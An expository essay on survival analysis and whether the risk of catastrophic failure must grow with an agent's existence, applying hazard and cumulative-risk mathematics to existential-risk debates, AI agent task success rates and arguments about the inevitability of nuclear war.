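# Does the risk of catastrophic failure grow inevitably with the length of an agent's existence?

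## What it means for risk to grow with time

Anything that persists over time can fail permanently. People die, machines break beyond repair, and species go extinct. Statisticians study how long such things last in survival analysis, and engineers do much the same in reliability theory. Philosophers have borrowed these methods to think about human extinction, and researchers who test AI systems have borrowed them to describe how software agents fail on long tasks. A question common to all this work is whether an agent is bound to fail catastrophically if it exists for long enough. An agent here is anything that persists and acts over time and can fail permanently, such as a person, a machine, an AI system, an institution, or humanity.

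The argument that the risk of catastrophic failure inevitably grows with time is that each further period of existence is another chance to fail, and an irreversible failure needs to happen only once. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) begin *Indefinite survival through backup copies* by stating that if an entity faces a fixed probability of dying in each period, its probability of having died approaches 1 as time goes to infinity. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reach the same result from the mathematics of gambling. Someone who takes a tiny risk of ruin, survives, and takes it again as another "one-off" will eventually go bust with probability 1. They conclude that policy makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

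The argument depends heavily on the risk being fixed, and even its strong proponents do not claim that everything that lasts must eventually fail. Sandberg and Armstrong also describe a risk that falls fast enough for its total to stay bounded, which gives an entity some chance of surviving indefinitely. Backup copies, their main subject, are another way to get such a chance. Taleb and colleagues accept that some classes of risk have a probability of practically zero, because the Earth has come through three billion years of natural variation.

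"Risk grows with time" can mean at least three things. The first, accumulation, is that the chance of having failed by a given date never goes down as the date moves later. The second, certainty, is that this chance rises to 1. The third, ageing, is that an old agent is more likely to fail in its next year than a young one. Accumulation is true by definition, but certainty and ageing both depend on assumptions about how the danger changes from one period to the next, and those assumptions may be wrong.

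### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

A catastrophic failure is one from which the agent cannot recover. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) makes the same distinction between "endurable" and "terminal" risks, contrasting them at several scales: a stolen car with a fatal crash, a national recession with a genocide, and the thinning of the ozone layer with an existential risk to humanity. Terminal outcomes need not be fatal. Bostrom includes permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, since the victim never gets back the life he or she could have had. The same event can be terminal for one agent and endurable for a larger one, so a claim about catastrophic failure has to specify the agent. For example, humanity could recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons, but many of the people caught in it would not.

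An error is recoverable if the agent can continue after it, however costly it was. A gambler who has lost nine tenths of his money can earn more and return to the table, but one who has lost everything is out of the game. Taleb and colleagues describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a line at which the process stops for good. Recoverable errors still affect survival, because they can weaken the agent and so change its chance of a failure that ends it.

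The hazard, written hₜ, is the probability of catastrophic failure in period t, given that the agent has survived up to that period. Few people die at age 105 because few reach it, but the hazard at that age is very high because it is calculated only among those who do. In *Discrete Time Models*, part of his Princeton notes on statistical models, Rodríguez points out that the hazard is a probability, not a rate, when time is divided into discrete periods. It therefore cannot exceed 1, whereas the hazard in continuous time can, according to *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024).

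The survival probability S(n) is the probability that no catastrophic failure has happened by the end of period n. The cumulative risk is the remainder, 1 − S(n): the chance of at least one catastrophic failure by then. One formula connects these quantities to the hazard:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

To survive through period n, the agent must survive period 1, then period 2 given that it survived period 1, and so on. With hazards of 10%, 20% and 5% in three successive years, the survival probability is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 68.4%, and the cumulative risk is 31.6%. Adding the hazards would give 35%, which is too high because it counts later hazards even in cases where the agent has already failed.

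Cumulative risk can never fall over time. No hazard is below zero, so no factor in the product is above 1, and adding a factor cannot raise the survival probability. The same result follows without the formula, because an agent that has failed by year ten has also failed by year eleven. This depends on failure being permanent. The probability that a machine is out of order can fall from one day to the next, because mechanics repair machines. But a claim that holds whatever the world is like gives no information about the world. An agent that became perfectly safe tomorrow would still satisfy this one, because its cumulative risk would stay constant.

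### Why the formula does not need independence

The product formula holds even if the years of a life are not independent in the way coin tosses are. A bad year may weaken the agent for the next one, and a near miss may teach it caution, but hₜ already includes these effects because it is conditional on survival up to period t. An appendix to *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) proves the formula in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability alone. The probability of surviving past a later time equals the probability of surviving past an earlier time, multiplied by the probability of surviving past the later time given survival past the earlier one. Repeating that step period by period gives the whole product.

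Suppose a type of machine has a 10% hazard in its first year, and that year's work leaves one in three of the surviving machines with a crack. In the second year, a cracked machine has a 25% chance of failing for good and a sound one has a 10% chance. The second-year hazard is then one third of 25% plus two thirds of 10%, which is 15%, and the chance of surviving both years is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Squaring the first-year survival rate would give 81%, which is too high because it assumes that year two is only as dangerous as year one.

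That assumption is easy to miss in the compact version of the formula. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, writes the cumulative risk to humanity over N centuries as 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the risk per century. This is the product formula with the same hazard in every century.

### The same first year, three different fates

Consider three agents that each face a 10% hazard in their first year. The first agent's hazard then halves every year (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the second's stays at 10%, and the third's rises by two percentage points a year (10%, 12%, 14% and so on). The product formula gives each agent's probability of surviving to the end of a given year.

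| Hazard after year 1 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 90.0% | 85.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Stays at 10% | 90.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| Rises by 2 points a year | 90.0% | 79.2% | 46.9% | 11.9% | 0.08% |

These agents all have the same chance of surviving the first year. By year twenty, the survival probability of the agent with the halving hazard has almost stopped falling, and it never drops below about 81%. The agent with the constant hazard has about a one in eight chance of surviving twenty years, and the agent with the rising hazard has less than a one in a thousand chance. The rising pattern cannot continue past year 46, when the hazard reaches 100%.

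Accumulation holds in every row of the table. Certainty holds for the constant and rising hazards but not for the halving one. Ageing holds only for the rising hazard. An agent that starts with a positive hazard and ages is certain to fail eventually, but the constant row shows that an agent can also be certain to fail without ageing. A falling hazard avoids certainty only if it falls fast enough.

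For an agent that has already lived ten years, only later hazards count. Its chance of living another ten is 99.98% with the table's halving hazard, 34.9% with the constant one (the same as at the start) and 0.7% with the rising one. So an old agent can be much safer than a young one even though its cumulative risk, measured from birth, is higher than ever. A high cumulative risk does not prove that an agent is in greater danger now, because risk accumulates even when the agent is not ageing.

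We need evidence to tell which row a real agent belongs in. Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, describes human beings as a case of ageing, with a hazard that rises exponentially on top of a constant background, but says only that the extinction of natural species looks roughly like a constant hazard. He also separates state risks, which last as long as the agent stays in some condition (asteroids and supernovas are his examples for humanity), from transition risks, which arise once, when the agent passes from one condition to another. A transition risk lowers the survival curve by a single step. If later hazards do not depend on when the transition happened, waiting longer adds nothing to this risk, so the premise that each further period is another chance to fail is false for it. Some events also never happen to part of a population. Rodríguez's *Survival Models* gives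 the example of marriage, which has a hazard at each age even though some people stay single for life.

Confusing hazard with cumulative risk can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Thorstad discusses Bostrom's 2013 argument that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would have enormous expected value, given how many people could live over the next billion years. The cut looks tiny as a change in cumulative risk. But Thorstad replies that for humanity to have even that small a chance (one in a hundred million) of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to be below two in a million, while many writers on the subject estimate 15 to 20% for this century. The hazard would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes the same hazard in all ten million centuries. If humanity's hazard were 20% now and then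 dropped quickly to almost nothing, as in the top row of the table, humanity could have a good chance of lasting the billion years without any such fall in the present century.

### The choice of clock

The period can be a flight, an action, or a stretch of work instead of a year. One example in Rodríguez counts menstrual cycles until conception. What "constant" means depends on the period chosen.

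Suppose a delivery drone has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on every flight, regardless of the drone's age, so its hazard per flight is constant. If the owner flies it 100 times in the first year, 200 times in the second and 300 in the third, its hazard per year rises from 9.5% to 18.1% to 25.9%, and an analyst who saw only the yearly figures would conclude that the drone was wearing out. If the owner instead starts with 100 flights and halves the number every year, the drone never makes more than 200 flights in total, and it has about an 82% chance of never crashing. The certainty argument holds when time is measured in flights, because enough flights would destroy the drone, but it fails on this schedule when time is measured in years, because the drone never makes enough flights however many years pass.

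Sandberg and Armstrong use a general version of this device. They rescale time so that each unit on the new clock contains the same amount of risk, which makes any changing hazard constant. The key question is then whether the new clock runs forever or stops at a finite reading. It stops if the original risk falls fast enough. Calling a hazard constant therefore tells us little unless we know which clock is being used and how far it will run.

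Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used tests by the research organisation METR to propose that an AI agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a human would need for the task. The resulting half-life, the time over which the chance of success halves, is measured in human minutes, not in the time the agent spends running. A failed task seldom ends the agent, but it ends that attempt, and the mathematics is the same. Ord has since given up the constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao objects that success rates plotted against task length cannot show this, because the tests include short and long tasks but never the same task at two lengths. Reading the curve as the course of a single attempt requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves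 like the first hour of a four-hour task, which the test results give no way to check.

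## Compounding a constant risk

The half-life that Ord proposed for AI agents belongs to the simplest case, a hazard that is the same in every period. Write r for that hazard. Each factor in the product formula is then 1 − r, and the probability of surviving n periods is

S(n) = (1 − r)ⁿ

A constant risk of 1% per century gives a 99% chance of surviving one century, a 98% chance of surviving two, and a 36.6% chance of surviving a hundred. Each century removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of survival, so that chance approaches zero however small the risk is. If the risk is very small, this can take longer than any period that anyone has reason to plan for.

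### The half-life and the mean

A simpler expression works well when r is small. The natural logarithm of 1 − r equals −r − r²/2 − r³/3 and so on, and for small r the first term is much larger than the rest. The logarithm of S(n) is then close to −rn, which gives

S(n) ≈ exp(−rn)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The approximation always comes out slightly too high, because it leaves out the remaining negative terms. For 100 periods at 1% it gives 36.8% instead of 36.6%. For ten periods at 20% it gives 13.5% instead of 10.7%, so the exact formula is better for large risks.

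Engineers who treat time as continuous use the exponential as an exact formula. *Exponential*, a page in the online handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the survival probability as exp(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per unit of time. A 20% probability of failure per century corresponds to a rate of 0.223 per century. The rate is higher than the probability because agents that fail early in the century can't fail again later in it.

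Setting S(n) to one half and solving for n gives a half-life of ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − r), or roughly 0.693/r. An agent is certain to begin period 1, begins period 2 with probability 1 − r, begins period 3 with probability (1 − r)², and so on. These probabilities sum to exactly 1/r, which is the mean number of periods an agent begins, and the mean number it completes is one fewer. At 20% per century, an agent begins five centuries on average and completes four. The mean is longer than the half-life because a minority of agents last far longer than the typical one.

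| Risk per century | Half-life (centuries) | Mean, 1/r (centuries) | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 5 | 10.7% | 1 in 5 billion | about 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 1% | 69 | 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The percentages along each diagonal of the table are nearly the same. Dividing the risk by ten and multiplying the time by ten barely changes the survival probability, because for small risks it depends almost entirely on the product rn.

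### When a small risk becomes a large one

Whether a constant risk is small or large therefore depends on how long the agent is exposed to it. The natural length of time for comparison is 1/r periods. After a tenth of that time, the agent has about a 90% chance of still existing. After 1/r periods the chance is about 37%, after 5/r it is 0.7%, and after 10/r it is 0.005%. In an example from NIST, items fail at a rate of 0.01 per hour, so 1/r is 100 hours, and 63% of them have failed by then.

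Over a long enough time, a risk that sounds negligible can make survival very unlikely. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives the example of a 0.001% risk of extinction per thousand years. The chance of surviving a billion years at that rate is about 0.0045%, because a billion years contains a million such periods, or 10/r, where r is the risk per period.

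The best-known constant rate for humanity comes from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government. It put the probability of extinction at 0.1% per year and used that rate to discount future benefits, since people may not exist to receive them. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, extends the same rate into the distant future. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years, and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. These results follow from the yardstick 1/r, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% per year. The three periods are a tenth of it, five times it and ten times it.

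The essay accepts the figure for a century as plausible but considers the long-run survival chances much too low. People have already been farming for roughly 10,000 years, so it would be odd to be nearly certain that they cannot last as long again. One explanation the essay offers is that the rate itself may be wrong, and it cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggested that Stern had exaggerated the risk by a factor of at least ten. An error of that size makes little difference over a century but can make an estimate for 10,000 years useless. At 0.01% per year, the chance of surviving a century rises only from 90% to 99%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises about 8,000 times, from 1 in 22,000 to 37%.

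Ng's lower rate only postpones the collapse. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving a million years is roughly 10⁻⁴³, and the chance of surviving ten million is roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴. An agent can't plausibly survive by luck for a hundred times 1/r. If humanity has any real prospect of lasting that long, its annual risk must already be much lower than this or become much lower.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

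Thorstad uses the same arithmetic in his reply to Bostrom about tiny reductions in existential risk, calling the hazard "period risk". In Bostrom's scenario, a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which allows about 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸ therefore saves 10⁸ lives in expectation. But the reduction can save that many only if it raises humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years by 10⁻⁸, so that chance must be at least 10⁻⁸ after the reduction.

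A billion years is ten million centuries, so the highest constant risk per century that allows this chance is the solution of

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

Taking logarithms gives 10,000,000 × r ≈ 18.42, so r ≈ 1.84 × 10⁻⁶. Thorstad's 2023 working paper and the shorter version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (Eevee and Thorstad 2023) both give 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. That figure would be correct for a survival chance of 10⁻⁷, so the error may be a lost factor of ten. Anyone quoting the number should check it against the final article, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, published in *Ethics* (Thorstad 2024). The correction doesn't affect the argument, because either value still requires a roughly 100,000-fold fall in the hazard.

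The argument is more vulnerable to doubts about the constant rate. Commenting on the forum post, Dan Keys asked whether the one-in-a-million figure was an average over ten million different centuries or a claim that every century is equally dangerous, which he found implausible. In his two-stage alternative, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the next billion, which makes its overall chance one in a million. Raising the first number from 1% to 1.01% adds the required 10⁻⁸ to the overall chance.

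That change requires only a small reduction in period risk. If the danger of the first thousand years is spread evenly, each of the ten centuries has a hazard of 36.9%, and it is enough to lower this century's hazard to 36.3% and leave the others unchanged. In Keys's example, then, a modest improvement now does what seemed to require a 100,000-fold reduction. The example still depends on a very low hazard later, however, because a 0.01% chance of surviving a billion years implies an average hazard of about 0.9 in a million per century during the second stage. Keys assumes that humanity will reach this level if it survives the first thousand years, whereas in Thorstad's calculation the intervention itself has to bring the hazard down.

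Thorstad replied that a constant hazard can serve as a rough average if the risk varies little between centuries, but misleads if the risk varies a lot. When most of the danger comes early, an average makes the future look more valuable than it is. If two futures have the same chance of reaching the billionth year, the one with the early danger loses more centuries on average, because humanity is more likely to die out near the start. He also asked for arguments that the hazard will fall, since assigning a probability to a model does not give anyone a reason to believe it. It is fair to ask this of anyone who relies on the time of perils, the hypothesis that humanity's risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. But a constant hazard over ten million centuries also needs an argument, which the formula does not provide.

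Thorstad's second complaint about cumulative risk is that it includes dangers that people alive today cannot influence. This complaint depends less on exactly how the hazard changes over time. People today may be able to make this century safer, and perhaps the next few, but they have much less influence over the risk a million centuries from now. A claim about cumulative risk can leave unclear which centuries an intervention is supposed to make safer.

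The difference can be large. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and one of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates that cost assuming that humanity also faces other extinction risks, that the total risk per century is constant, and that the spending reduces the risk in one century only. He gets $35,000 to $100,000 if the total risk is 20% per century, which makes the average future only a few centuries long, and $1,800 to $5,000 if it is 1%. The results differ twentyfold because the mean life is 1/r. A humanity that survives this century can expect about 100 centuries at 1% but only five at 20%.

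### Why a long past gives no security

Suppose an agent with a constant hazard r has already survived n periods. Its chance of surviving another m is (1 − r)ⁿ⁺ᵐ divided by (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals (1 − r)ᵐ. This does not depend on n, so the agent's age makes no difference to its future risk. An agent with a 1% hazard per century that has lasted 500 centuries, five times the average, has a 36.6% chance of lasting 100 more, the same as when it was new. Its mean remaining life is still 100 centuries, so it is neither safer than a new agent nor overdue for failure.

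Statisticians call this property memorylessness. *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data*, a guide from the statistical software maker Minitab, advises against using the exponential distribution for a ball bearing, which becomes more likely to fail as it wears. A constant hazard fits better when the danger comes from outside and does not gradually damage the agent. NIST gives the arrival of alpha particles from cosmic rays as an example of events with a constant rate. A component that only a stray particle could destroy would face the same risk of failure in its tenth year as in its first.

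A civilisation seems less likely to fit this description. *How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán, 2023) extends a model by Ord for estimating the value of reducing existential risk. In one version, the risk is high for a while and then settles at a constant 1 in 10,000 per period. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum took the period to be a year and considered a technologically advanced civilisation that had survived for two million years after its dangerous era. Intuitively, such a civilisation has a decent chance of lasting another million years, but under the model that chance is only about 10⁻⁴³. The commenter concluded that a model with a constant risk of 1/n per period becomes wildly implausible when extended far beyond n periods.

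The report's author replied that the same setting looks different over a shorter time, since it gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each century. He agreed that the risk was unlikely to stay the same over long eras, but thought it might rise as well as fall. Another forum commenter made a similar objection to *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier work by Thorstad. The commenter found it absurd that even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, which that work treats as low, makes it practically impossible for humanity to last ten billion years.

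These objections are stronger against the particular numbers than against the idea of a constant hazard. At 1 in 10,000 per year, a civilisation has a chance of about 10⁻⁸⁷ of lasting two million years, so finding one that old would be an overwhelming reason to reject that figure. A constant hazard of one in a million per year would fit much better. The civilisation would have a 14% chance of reaching two million years and, if it did, a 37% chance of lasting another million. That is close to what the commenter intuitively expects, even though the hazard never changes.

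Memorylessness therefore holds only for someone who already knows the rate. If the rate is uncertain, a long record of survival is evidence that it is low, so an observer has good reason to lower their estimate of the agent's danger, even though the danger itself has stayed the same. People often cite this uncertainty in reply to Thorstad's calculation, too.

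## Testing whether a changing risk adds up to certain failure

A constant hazard, however small, makes eventual failure certain. Most real hazards change, though, and a changing hazard may or may not have the same result. The outcome depends on the sum of the hazards over all future periods. Provided that no single hazard equals 1, the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever if this sum is finite, and will eventually fail with probability 1 if it is infinite.

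### Why the test works

Suppose first that the total is infinite. For any number x, 1 − x is never larger than exp(−x). Replacing each factor in the product formula with this larger quantity gives

S(n) ≤ exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

As the sum inside the brackets grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so S(n) must shrink to zero as well.

Suppose the total is finite. Then after some period, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. An agent that gets that far has a better than even chance of never failing, because the chance of failing at least once is never more than the sum of the hazards. Its chance of getting that far is a product of finitely many factors, each above zero because no hazard equals 1. Multiplying these two positive chances gives a positive chance of surviving forever.

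Mathematicians often prove the same result with logarithms, as in *proof of convergence criterion for infinite product* (cvalente, 2013). When h is small, the logarithm of 1 − h is very close to −h, so the sum of the logarithms and the sum of the hazards are either both finite or both infinite.

Changing the hazards over any limited stretch of time can't make a finite total infinite or an infinite total finite. If the total is finite, a terrible century lowers an agent's chance of surviving forever but doesn't reduce it to zero. An agent whose later hazards have an infinite total is certain to fail eventually, even if it first has a very safe century. Whether failure is certain therefore depends entirely on hazards in the distant future, which nobody has observed.

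### Why a falling hazard may not be enough

Suppose that the hazard in period t is 1/(t + 1), so that it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chances of surviving each period are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and when they are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. What remains is

S(n) = 1/(n + 1)

This agent's hazard keeps falling and eventually drops below any positive level, but its survival probability still tends to zero. By period 999 the hazard is one in a thousand, and so is the chance of having survived that long. The hazards form the harmonic series without its first term, and their total grows without limit, though very slowly. PlanetMath's *infinite product of differences* also uses the harmonic series to show how a product can be zero when none of its factors is.

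If the hazard is 1/(t + 1)² instead, it runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Similar cancelling gives

S(n) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1))

which is 75% after one period, 55% after ten, and never less than 50%. The total hazard is about 0.64. This agent has an even chance of surviving forever, although it is never completely safe in any period.

Sandberg and Armstrong find that for hazards of the form k/tᵅ, where k sets the level and α sets how fast the hazard falls, the total is finite if α is greater than 1 and infinite if α is 1 or less. But even a finite total can leave almost no chance of surviving forever. With hazards of 1/(t + 1) raised to the power 1.01, the total is close to 100 and the chance is less than 10⁻⁴³. When the individual hazards are small, the chance of surviving forever is roughly exp(−total), where the total takes the place that rn had for a constant hazard.

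A more realistic example is a risk that starts at 1% a year and declines smoothly, halving every 50 years. In continuous time, the total is the starting rate multiplied by the halving time and divided by ln 2:

0.01 × 50 / 0.693 ≈ 0.72

The chance of surviving forever is exp(−0.72), or about 49%. Half of the total hazard falls in the first 50 years. If the risk instead fell in steps, staying at 1% for 50 years, then at 0.5% for the next 50, and so on, the total hazard would be 1 and the chance of surviving forever would be about 37%.

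### The effect of a hazard floor

A hazard floor is a positive level below which the hazard never falls. The table compares an agent that faces only the declining risk with one that also faces an assumed floor of 0.001% a year (1 in 100,000).

| Years survived | Declining risk only | Declining risk plus 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| 1,000 | 48.6% | 48.1% |
| 10,000 | 48.6% | 44.0% |
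| 100,000 | 48.6% | 17.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 48.6% | 0.002% |

Over a million years the floor adds 10 to the total hazard, which cuts the chance of survival by a factor of about 22,000 (exp(10)). Any floor eventually has this effect, because a fixed positive number added up forever has no limit. For roughly the first 500 years, the declining part of the risk is larger than the floor. People living then would see the danger fall steadily and would have little reason to suspect that the decline would stop.

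There is an intuitive argument that every agent has such a floor. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that finite beings in a probabilistic universe always have some chance of dying from a random fluctuation. A person's head could, in principle, quantum-tunnel away from the body. They add that no finite treatment or safety technology can prevent every random event.

This is a good reason to think that the hazard never reaches zero. But a hazard floor is a stronger claim, because it requires the hazard to stay above a fixed positive number forever. A hazard of 1/(t + 1)², for example, is never zero, yet it leaves an even chance of surviving forever. Anyone who concludes that disaster is certain because the risk can never be eliminated has to explain why the remaining risk can't keep shrinking. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest one possible explanation, that matter may eventually become too unstable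 to store information. No agent could prevent this by improving its defences, but it would happen in the very distant future and wouldn't show that any danger facing people today has a floor.

### A system with finitely many states

The strongest argument for inevitability derives a hazard floor instead of assuming one. It uses a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. If the system has finitely many states, the probabilities never change, and failure can be reached from every state, perhaps through several steps, then the system eventually fails with probability 1.

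In an invented example, the world is either calm or in crisis each year. A calm year has a 5% chance of being followed by a crisis, and is otherwise followed by another calm year. A crisis has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic war, and otherwise leads to a calm year. War never follows a calm year directly, but a world that is calm now still has a 0.5% chance (5% of 10%) of being at war within two years. A world in crisis has a chance of at least 10%. The risk over the next two years is therefore at least 0.5% in either state. Because this minimum risk recurs every two years, war is certain eventually, and the average wait from a calm year is 210 years.

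The general proof works the same way. If there are m states apart from failure, the shortest route from any of them to failure takes at most m steps, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. From each state, the probability of failing within m steps is therefore positive. The smallest of these probabilities, p, is also positive because there are finitely many states. The chance of surviving k stretches of m steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

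Learning keeps failure from being certain only if the agent can keep learning without limit, or if it learns something that removes the danger for good. People learn from crises and install better communications, which may lower the 5% and the 10%, and p with them. A defender of the argument can treat these lessons as part of the state, so that "calm with a hotline" and "calm without a hotline" become separate states, each with its own fixed probabilities. If the agent can hold only a limited number of lessons, the system is still finite and the theorem still applies.

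An agent can learn without limit only if it can grow without limit, which requires infinitely many states, and then there may be no smallest p. For example, an agent might climb a ladder on which, at rung t, it fails with probability 1/(t + 1)² and otherwise moves up to the next rung. Each rung's failure probability is fixed and above zero, but an agent that starts at rung 1 has an even chance of climbing forever. An agent could grow in this way by making more and more backup copies of itself, though this growth may not be able to continue. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the speed of light restricts the number of copies to growing with the cube of time, and that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put new material out of reach.

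If the danger can be removed for good, failure can no longer be reached from every state. Suppose that each calm year in the example also has a 1% chance of leading to a permanent peace, from which no war can start, and that the chance of another calm year drops from 95% to 94%. The probability that war ever happens then falls from 1 to one third, even though neither of the dangerous probabilities has changed, because permanent peace usually arrives before war does.

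Even if all the premises are true, the theorem gives no useful estimate of when failure will occur. For example, a machine might have a one-in-ten chance of a fault each second and fail only after 30 consecutive faults. This system has just 31 states and will certainly fail eventually, but its average lifetime is about 10³⁰ seconds, more than two trillion times the present age of the universe.

### Is nuclear war inevitable?

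People have argued about these questions for decades with nuclear weapons. Here the hazard is the chance of nuclear war in a given year if none has happened yet. A nuclear war need not be a catastrophic failure for humanity as a whole, since people might survive and rebuild, but the same mathematics applies to the first occurrence of any event.

In a 1960 address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told scientists that they faced an "either-or". Countries could agree to restrict nuclear arms, starting with a ban on tests, though he admitted that this carried some risk. Otherwise the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. China and several other states would then have nuclear bombs within six years, he said, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty, reasoning from the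 odds that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness.

Later writers have made Snow's prediction sound more absolute than it was. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, wrote in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) that Snow had called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Snow's phrase in his address was "statistical truth", and he made the ten-year deadline depend on there being no test agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963, so the conditions for his prediction were never fully met.

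The prediction was also weak because compounding can make an event certain over unlimited time, but not within ten years unless the hazard in one of those years is 1. Even a 99% chance within ten years would require a constant hazard of about 37% a year. Nye adds that many people thought a war within a century would be enough to justify Snow. A 99% chance over a century would require about 4.5% a year, which is less extreme but still high. Snow offered no estimate of the annual risk, so nothing supported his certainty about the deadline.

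Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, made the argument from repeated chances more carefully in his 1980s essay *Nuclear War*. He starts with a gambler who doubles his bet on a coin toss until he wins. With unlimited funds, the gambler is bound to win eventually. Hellman then changes the game so that the player is shot the first time he guesses wrong. The chance of surviving 30 tosses is about one in a billion. Replacing the coin with a six-chambered revolver holding one bullet only delays the player's death. The same is true of a 600-chambered revolver, although someone who plays that version once a day has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month.

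Hellman compares the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette with a many-chambered gun. The world pulls the trigger whenever a small war might draw in the great powers or a warning system malfunctions. He reports that the United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Each carried only a small risk, but he concludes that over a century such risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable". He argues that neither freezing the arsenals nor cutting them from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 would change this. In his view, the only way to survive is to "put down the gun", by which he means giving up war as a way of thinking.

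The finite-sum test confirms Hellman's point about single cuts. Halving a constant hazard once doubles the average wait, but the total hazard over time is still infinite. He doesn't consider a series of cuts. A 1% annual risk that is halved once and then stays at 0.5% makes war certain eventually, while one that keeps halving every 50 years leaves a 49% chance that war never happens. Hellman also says that even eliminating all nuclear weapons would not alter the logic, because people would still know how to build them and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. A similar objection applies to his own remedy, giving up the mentality of war, because people could return to it. If the chance of a return stayed above some fixed level, and a return could lead to nuclear war, war would again be certain.

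*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) models an annual risk of war that begins at a given probability and falls by a reduction factor each year. If the reduction factor is constant, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting probability. If there is no reduction, or if the proportion by which the risk falls itself decreases at a constant rate, the eventual probability is 1.

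The first result follows from the sum of a geometric series. If the hazard starts at h and falls each year to a fraction q of its previous level, the total is h/(1 − q), which is finite. The result for shrinking reductions is more surprising, because the risk keeps falling every year. Suppose the risk starts at 1%, and people reduce it by 20% of its level after the first year, by 10% after the second, by 5% after the third, and so on. These reductions add up to only 40%. An agent can survive an endless series of hazards if their total is finite, and for the same reason some of the risk remains after an endless series of reductions with a finite total. It levels off at a hazard floor of about 0.65% a year. Such diminishing returns seem quite likely in arms control, where negotiators may reach the easy agreements first.

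As an example of a constant reduction factor, Nye quotes Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, who calculated that if the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of the year before, the probability of war for all time is 5%. The calculation is correct, since 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. But the schedule is demanding, because the annual risk would have to be about one in seven million after 50 years and below one in a hundred million after about 62 years. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later book chapter, compares the second figure to the annual chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact. If progress stopped after ten years, the annual risk would stay at about 0.1%, and the risk over the following century would be about 10%, twice Garwin's figure for all time.

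Garwin's calculation also answers an argument that Nye attributes to people who want to abolish nuclear weapons, that the risk would never reach zero even if we halved it every year. Even so, a risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every year adds up to only 2% over all time. Nye himself overstates how fast a constant risk accumulates when he writes that a 1% chance of nuclear war over 40 years will have grown to 99% after 8,000 years. Compounding 1% over 200 periods gives about 87%, and reaching 99% would take roughly 18,000 years.

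Nye's main objection is that human decisions, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. He compares international politics to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds of the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. A limited accident might likewise frighten leaders into reducing the risk of a larger war.

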